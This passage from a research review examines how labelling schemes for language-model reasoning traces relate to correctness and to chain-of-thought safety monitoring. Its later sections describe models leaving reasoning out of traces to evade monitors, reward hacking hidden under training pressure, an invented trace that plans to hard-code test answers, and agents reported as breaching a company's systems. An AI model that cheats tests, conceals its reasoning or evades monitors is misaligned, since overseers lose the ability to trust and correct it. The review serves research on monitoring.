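| Easy | +44.2 points | +7.5 points | 0.76 |
| Hard | +30.4 points | +34.9 points | 0.48 |

A trace with little hesitation is more likely to be correct on easy problems, but on hard problems the balance does not predict correctness. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC there is 0.44 to 0.51.

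Lee, Queen and Zou suggest that reflection harms performance on easy problems and may help on hard ones. But a model may hesitate on an easy problem because it is already struggling. Differences between models could also contribute to the pattern, because most models solve the easy problems and the wrong traces come mainly from the few that don't.

Their evidence that reflection helps on hard problems comes from a narrower comparison. Towards the end of incorrect traces, INFERRING exceeded HYPOTHESIZING by up to 6.6 points more than in correct ones, perhaps because the models produced an answer too soon. But Lee, Queen and Zou compared these two operators after the broader comparison had found no effect, so the result needs testing on new traces.

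Even if hesitation doesn't cause wrong answers, an operator count is of limited use without knowing how hard the problem is. The same share of BACKTRACKING is associated with wrong answers on easy problems but not on hard ones.

### Behavioral Lift

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, published in August, asked whether reasoning models show more of the behaviours that accompany right answers. They define the Behavioral Lift of a behaviour *b* as

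Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

For example, text models were right in 71.3% of traces with self-correction and 58.9% of traces without it, so self-correction has a Lift of +12.4 percentage points.

The 15,282 traces come from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight work with text and seven with text and images, and both groups include reasoning models and ordinary ones. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace, using definitions that apply equally to text and images. The last two columns show how often the behaviours occurred on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

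| Behaviour | What GPT-4o looked for | Lift, text | Lift, images | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | Uses the appropriate facts or framework | +80.3 | +53.7 | 78.9% | 74.4% |
| Confidence calibration | Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Self-awareness | Recognises missing information | +52.7 | +62.0 | 52.6% | 36.8% |
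| Goal tracking | Follows progress towards a goal | +52.5 | +30.6 | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Evidence citation | Grounds claims in the question | +49.1 | +34.9 | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| Planning | Breaks the problem into steps | +26.3 | +6.6 | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| Self-correction | Revises an earlier step | +12.4 | +20.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% |
| Hypothesis testing | Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +1.0 | 42.8% | 12.8% |
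| Uncertainty acknowledgment | Expresses doubt or confusion | −13.9 | −16.1 | 43.5% | 8.1% |

Reasoning models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt several times as often as ordinary models do. These three behaviours have some of the lowest Lift, while the behaviours with the highest Lift are about equally common in both kinds of model. Nyandwi and colleagues call this the Amplification–Lift Gap. The gap doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because they also found it in an early version of the OLMo-3 reasoning model that had only learned from examples. That version corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for its ordinary counterpart.

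Part of the gap comes from the kinds of labels being compared. "Self-correction" records that something happened, whereas "knowledge alignment" includes a judgement that the model used the appropriate knowledge. A label that contains a favourable judgement will naturally accompany right answers. The difference is large for the image models, where mentioning something in the image had a Lift of −3.3 points and making accurate claims about it had a Lift of +60.9.

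### A judge who knew the answer

GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while it labelled each trace. This is a particular problem for confidence calibration, because a judge who knows that an answer is wrong may see any confident trace as overconfident. The label would then partly reflect whether the answer was right.

The figures suggest that GPT-4o's knowledge of the answer influenced its labels. It found calibrated confidence in 84.7% of correct text traces but only 0.6% of incorrect ones. A model that reasons weakly, admits that it is unsure and then gets the answer wrong is well calibrated, and such traces should not be that rare. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label was also rare among lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was not. GPT-4o therefore did more than copy the result. But it also knew the answer when it identified the lucky guesses.

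Agreement between judges doesn't remove the problem if all of them saw the answer. On 600 mathematics traces, GPT-4o and three other language models agreed at a kappa of 0.56–0.81 for confidence calibration, 0.53–0.82 for self-correction, 0.71–0.79 for uncertainty and 0.51–0.59 for hypothesis testing. The average over all behaviours was only 0.46–0.56. In a manual check of 120 traces, agreement with GPT-4o was much higher, at a kappa of 0.90, but the check covered only six behaviours. Relabelling the same traces with the answer hidden would show how much of the Lift remains.

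### Comparing traces on the same question

Nyandwi and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that ReasonOps lacks. They generated eight traces per question from a single model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the accuracy of traces with and without a behaviour on the same question. This controls for both the difficulty of the question and the identity of the model. They used 250 MATH-500 questions for text and did the same for images with questions from MathVista. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

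| Behaviour | Text, reasoning | Text, ordinary | Images, reasoning | Images, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +30.5 | +51.8 | +18.6 | +34.2 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 | +15.3 | +6.2 |
| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 | +2.8 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.6 | −9.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |

Nyandwi and colleagues read this as confirming their ranking, and it does for hypothesis testing and uncertainty, but self-correction ranks much higher here than in the pooled data. For the reasoning models, it ranks fifth of the nine behaviours on text and third on images, ahead of self-awareness both times. Models probably correct themselves more on hard questions, which makes self-correction look less useful when all questions are pooled. So reasoning models do show more of at least one behaviour that accompanies correct answers.

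Self-correction also matters most in traces that contain mistakes. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without. Traces with no mistakes gain nothing from self-correction, which is another reason its overall Lift is modest.

Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the behaviours cause right answers. They did try changing the behaviour through the prompt. When they asked Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the appropriate framework and notice missing information, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they instead asked it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. The differences had the same direction on two other benchmarks, though on GPQA they were too small to be conclusive.

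The accuracy result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's labels, but it doesn't show which behaviour made the difference. With the helpful prompt, the share of MATH-500 traces with calibrated confidence rose only from 58.6% to 62.0%, and self-awareness fell slightly, while expressions of doubt dropped from 55.0% to 33.8%.

### Which sentences change the outcome

A label can predict a correct answer even if the labelled sentence does not influence that answer. Bogdan and colleagues measured influence by changing the trace and observing the effects. They used three methods on 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems.

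Their main method is resampling. They stop the model just before a sentence and let it continue 100 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. They keep only those continuations in the first set that begin with a sentence different in meaning from the original. The more the two sets of final answers differ, the more the original sentence mattered.

In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which led it to the right answer, 19. Accuracy had been falling over the previous sentences, but it rose sharply when the continuations included sentence 13.

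Across the traces, sentences that plan or express uncertainty had more influence than calculations. But calculations matter most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be the sentence that changes the answer, even though an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable. In this small sample, their labels separate sentences with different effects.

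The other two methods examine the model's attention, which controls how much it draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Some parts of the attention mechanism focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that involve planning, doubt or checking. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the words in each later sentence.

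The three methods agree only weakly. Scores from the attention patterns and from blocking attention correlated with the resampling scores at 0.22 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. They acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

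### Links in the text and links in the model

If a later step depends on an earlier one in the text, blocking attention to the earlier step should disrupt the later one. Lee and colleagues tested this by calculating blocking scores for pairs of steps and checking whether the pairs with high scores were the ones ReasoningFlow links.

For QwQ-32B's traces on AIME, the scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest ones before it. Steps that are close together influence each other more and are also more likely to be linked, which explains most of the match. Readers most need annotations for long-distance links, such as one from an early result to a check many steps later, but the scores provided little information about them.

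### Labels in a model's activations

Other studies find that models do represent something like the labels. The eight labels in *Thought Anchors* build on a framework by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), they looked for a direction in the model's activations, called a steering vector, that corresponds to each labelled behaviour. Adding this vector to the activations while the model reasons should produce more of the behaviour, and subtracting it should produce less.

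On 50 new tasks, this worked for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The labels therefore correspond to something that affects what the model writes. But a vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often could also raise the backtracking count, so the count alone doesn't show that the model was reconsidering anything.

In September, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined wording more closely in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They used eight labels, including recall, deduction and arithmetic, based on George Pólya's 1945 account of mathematical problem solving. GPT-5 labelled the traces, and it matched the majority of annotators on 76% of the 84 passages that people also labelled, with a kappa of 0.72. Jeong and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the model's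 activations.

For Qwen3-8B, the probe's average AUC was 0.937. A classifier that saw only which words a passage contained reached 0.849, and one that saw only its position in the trace reached 0.718. Further results also suggest that the probe detects more than vocabulary:

- In the middle layers of the model, the same word had different activations depending on the label of the passage around it.
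- Blocking attention to the 30 tokens before a passage weakened the signal for its label, so the signal depends partly on context.
- The probe still worked on passages with factual errors, with an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.971 for similar passages without errors.

The result for errors means that a probe could recognise an arithmetic step whether or not the arithmetic is right. A scheme that describes function should label steps this way, but the label is then weak evidence of correctness.

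The comparison with word counts is fairly weak, because a word count ignores order and context. GPT-5 chose the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain enough information to identify them. The probe shows that the model's activations encode the kind of step it is writing, but not that the model uses the step to reach its answer. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether changing these activations changes the reasoning.

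### Steps that barely affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured whether models use their steps. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, ask the model to answer immediately, and see how much less likely its original final answer becomes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

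TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are damaged. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The step added little when the earlier steps were intact, because they already supported the answer, but it could partly make up for damage to them.

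Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is close to zero. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, and nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one case, a model simplified a trigonometric expression and checked the result. Corrupting the check had almost no effect on the model's answer.

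A scheme that labels text cannot distinguish a check the model uses from one it ignores. In the polynomial trace, the model might have given the same answer even if its recheck had come to 3 instead of 0. The check would then have made no difference, but its label and links would be the same as if it had.

A low score doesn't always mean that a step plays no part in the model's reasoning. A model that ignores a corrupted check may have noticed that the check is wrong, which is good reasoning. The method also forces an immediate answer, and Bogdan and colleagues found that forced answers understate the importance of plans. A plan may also contain no numbers for the method to alter.

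Zhao and colleagues support their score by deleting steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half barely reduced accuracy on MATH, while removing high-scoring steps reduced it quickly. This shows that the model didn't need the low-scoring steps to answer, but it may have needed them earlier to write the steps that remained.

They also found a direction in the activations that affects whether a model uses a step. In some cases, a model wrote a correct check but didn't use it, and followed earlier wrong steps to a wrong answer. Pushing the check's activations along this direction fixed up to about 51% of these cases.

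### Two readings of the mismatch

One interpretation of these results is that the model reaches some of its answers by means other than the steps it writes, even though the probes show that it represents what kind of step it is writing. Labels and links would then accurately describe the written argument, but only part of how the model reaches its answers. The corrupted checks are the best evidence for this interpretation.

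Alternatively, the trace may reflect the computation, but the measurements may be too crude to show it. Blocking attention to a step has little effect if the model restates the result later, even though the result still matters. The blocking scores also agree only weakly with the other measures of influence in *Thought Anchors*, so their poor match with ReasoningFlow may come largely from noise. ReasoningFlow's automatic links also contain errors. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which distance alone distorted such measurements.

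Both could be true of different steps, and an experiment could help tell them apart. Instead of blocking a step, researchers could change its content, such as by replacing the root −2 with −3 wherever it appears up to that point, and then let the model continue many times. If the text reflects the computation, steps that depend on the root should change more often than unlinked steps at the same distance. Comparing steps at the same distance would rule out nearness as the explanation, and changing every copy of the root would prevent the model from recovering the original value from a restatement.

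## What the labels can add to safety monitoring

To monitor reasoning traces, developers usually give a language model the trace and a description of the behaviour that worries them, and the model judges whether the trace shows it. They do this without an annotation scheme. One frontier model typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text in this way, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a model-based reviewer is one of several layers. It comes after probes of the monitored model's activations and before an investigative agent, further automated investigation and human responders.

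OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the trace can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

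Researchers often score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad traces it flags by the share of harmless traces it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad traces and leaves 80% of the harmless ones unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

### Three uses for a scheme

Labels could help such a monitor find the relevant part of a long trace, detect that a new version of a model reasons differently, or check whether a model used a reason it stated. Researchers have used labels to tell different models apart, which is a partial test of the second use. The other two are proposals.

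The longest trace in OwlSight's training data had 263,900 tokens, and a plan to misbehave may take up one sentence. Labels could direct a monitor to plans and changes of method first, but if it reads only those passages, it will miss misbehavior elsewhere in the trace. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad traces when it reads everything, and the selected passages contain the incriminating sentence in 85% of the traces it catches. Unless the monitor is better at spotting misbehavior in shorter texts, it will catch only 68% of bad traces when it reads just the selected passages.

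Computing requirements also limit the choice of scheme. ReasoningFlow needs a language model to read the whole trace before it can identify any passage, so it saves no reading. ReasonOps requires little enough computation, but it has no label for planning. A fair test would compare the same monitor's performance on the full trace, on passages chosen by label, and on random passages of the same total length.

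A developer could look for changes between two versions of a model by running both on the same prompts and comparing how often each label occurs. ReasonOps and LOT can identify which model wrote a trace, but they compared different models, not successive versions of one. ReasonOps also relies partly on phrases a model tends to use. The developer would therefore need to know how much label frequencies vary between two batches from the *same* version, and whether the labels reveal anything that trace length doesn't.

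A change in the counts can also mislead. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 about a small training run that put pressure directly on the reasoning text. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) rose by 26% in relative terms, but words about hacking became 61% less frequent, so anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

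Checking whether a model used a stated reason requires links between the steps of its trace, because a model may mention a shortcut and then either reject it or build the rest of its reasoning on it. Lee and colleagues already follow errors through ReasoningFlow graphs to the final answer, and the same search could start from a stated reason. But language models often miss links when they annotate traces, which could make a reason look unused. Even a complete graph would show only how the reason is used in the text, which may differ from how it is used in the model's computation.

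### Two traces with the same labels

The main limit is that most schemes label the form of the reasoning, while intent lies in its content. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of any list, and five tests will check the function. Here are two invented traces:

| ReasonOps label | Harmless trace | Trace that plans to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| CONSTRAINING | We need to return the median of any list. | We need to pass the five tests. |
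| INITIATING | Let me check how the tests treat an empty list. | Let me check which lists the tests use. |
| BACKTRACKING | Wait, let me reread the rule for even lengths. | Wait, let me see whether those lists ever change. |
| HYPOTHESIZING | So perhaps I should sort the list and average the middle two. | So perhaps I should store the five expected answers. |
| INFERRING | So the answer is a function that sorts first. | So the answer is a function that looks them up. |

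The labels follow the common openings that Lee, Queen and Zou list for each operator. Both traces get the same five labels in the same order, so no analysis of the operators could tell them apart. ThinkARM and ReasoningFlow would probably not tell them apart either, because corresponding sentences have the same function: a goal, two things to look up, a proposal and a conclusion. A monitor that read the words would easily distinguish the two traces.

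ReasonOps filters out content words by design. Relaxing the filters wouldn't help here, because the incriminating words come after the first three words of the sentence.

A designer could add a label such as "aims at the test instead of the task", but whoever applied it would have to understand what the sentence meant, which the monitor already does. The designer would also have to anticipate every kind of misbehaviour.

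### OwlSight: a target for each trace

Yan and colleagues' OwlSight lets the user choose what to look for each time. It is a small language model that receives a trace, the task and a description of one target, called a Factor. The description includes the criteria for counting the target as "Applied". The target must have shaped the reasoning or behaviour of the model that produced the trace, and a mention isn't enough. For example, if a trace uses one theorem to simplify an exponent, OwlSight should answer "Applied" for that theorem and "Not Applied" for a method that the trace never uses.

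Targets can be specific or broad. For sycophancy, a specific target is whether a particular hint from an authority moved the model towards answer B, while a broad one is whether the model gave in to outside pressure at all. Yan and colleagues trained the main version on 17,812 trace-target pairs in 11 categories.

OwlSight also handles long traces without labelling any steps. It divides them into overlapping windows, scores each window against the target, and averages the two highest scores. These windows could also point a human reader to the suspicious passages, so labels would have to outperform them.

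The table shows the flagging score described above, multiplied by 100, on a test set of 15,971 traces. For each row, the comparison column shows the highest score among four general-purpose language models, which received the same targets in the form of instructions.

| Category | OwlSight, specific target | Best general model, specific | OwlSight, broad target | Best general model, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
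| Sycophancy | 78 | 76 | 79 | 61 |
| Privacy | 75 | 72 | 64 | 33 |
| Sabotage | 86 | 95 | 66 | 98 |
| Deception | 49 | 65 | 46 | 65 |
| Reward hacking | 18 | 41 | 41 | 58 |
| Average of all 11 | 70 | 68 | 67 | 55 |

OwlSight has the best average score, but a general model beats it at detecting sabotage, deception and reward hacking, which are among the behaviours a safety monitor most needs to catch. OwlSight scores 18 on specific reward-hacking targets, while a coin toss would score 25. It may still rank the traces sensibly but flag too few or too many, because Yan and colleagues used one threshold for all categories.

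How someone describes the target can matter more than which model reads the trace. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 41 on reward hacking with specific targets and 3 with broad ones.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether OwlSight responds to the target or just to the trace. They kept the trace fixed and swapped the correct target for another. OwlSight scored the correct target higher in 94–100% of pairs, and small changes in wording made almost no difference. In the sabotage test, however, it still gave the wrong target an average score of 0.83 out of 1, which might have caused a false alarm for a user.

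It also worked on traces from two models not seen in training, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash. It scored 76–85 for skill use, compared with at most 29 for the two general models in that test. But it scored only 15–16 at judging whether GLM had followed instructions, less than half GPT-5.6-Luna's score. The test did not cover sabotage, deception or reward hacking, where transfer matters most, so transfer remains uncertain for those behaviors.

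Guard models, which check for a predefined list of safety violations, averaged at most 49 with specific targets and 41 with broad ones. This supports the case against fixed lists, though OwlSight had the advantage of being trained on the same 11 categories.

People use OwlSight to answer one question about a trace, and they have to think of that question first, so it does not replace an annotation scheme. A scheme that labels every step could reveal a change that nobody was looking for, much as LOT revealed unexpected behaviours.

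### Correct answers from invalid derivations

Whether or not a monitor uses labels, the reasoning it reads may be unsound even when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use.

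In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. To count the organs in a manatee, the model should add 18 and 21. If it takes the 21 from the number of manatees per marsh, the total is still right but the step is invalid. ThinkARM would label both versions "Implement". A ReasoningFlow graph could show the difference, because its links would lead back to different quantities.

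Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On familiar problems, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

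Lucky guesses don't fully explain this. If nearly all valid traces led to correct answers, about 30% of the invalid ones must have too, whereas always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

They then damaged the training traces to see how much the content mattered:

| Training traces | Correct at 15 operations | Correct at 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
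| 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9% | 17.4% |

None of the traces from the model trained with 10% shuffling passed the checks, yet its answers were as good as those of the model trained on valid traces. Heavier damage reduced accuracy sharply, so the traces did affect the answers. A trace can therefore help a model without being a valid argument for its answer.

These models have 124 million parameters and learned by imitating synthetic traces, so we can infer little about frontier models from the percentages. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they didn't measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a correct answer as proof that its trace is sound, especially on problems harder than those in training. An invalid step also isn't evidence of bad intent.

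### How much reasoning models still write down

Monitoring also depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why traces might provide such evidence. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing, because it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token and has to use the text as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks that don't require it. Korbak and colleagues considered this tendency less dependable, and warned that even on hard tasks the text might leave out the incriminating part.

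Early results were encouraging for monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their traces, such as using only lowercase letters, on more than 13,000 tasks. Frontier models followed the instructions in 0.1–15.4% of cases. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models would also have difficulty disguising their reasoning.

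The later findings in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) are less reassuring. OpenAI studied what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models can do more without written reasoning if their base model is better at predicting text or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. In the earlier study, one small model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to depend on the training. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

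On December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their evidence comes from AISI's tests of unreleased models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

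### Training models to be easier to monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can train models to write more informative traces. Its method rewards a trace for making the model's output easier to predict. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and a program compares how likely an output is after its own trace with how likely it is on average after all the traces.

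For example, suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be ln(1) = 0, because the trace would give no information about what the model was going to do. In the median example, the reward would be low if the model planned in its trace to sort the list but then produced a table of stored answers.

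The method needs no behaviour labels and no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The method concentrates on the least informative traces. A further penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tried it on models whose traces had become less informative:

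- They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered a language model's rating of its monitorability on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On AIME, it recovered only 24%.
- Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its traces. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms increased only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

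This is good evidence that training can repair some of the damage, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. It answers OpenAI's forecast less well, because a trace can make the output predictable without revealing why the model chose it, and the reward does not stop a model from doing more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Links between steps might help measure that change. A developer could give successive versions of a model the same problems and count the results that have no visible support, like the root −2 in the polynomial trace. A rise could mean that more of the work was happening outside the text, or only that the newer version skipped obvious steps. Someone would have to read examples to find out which.
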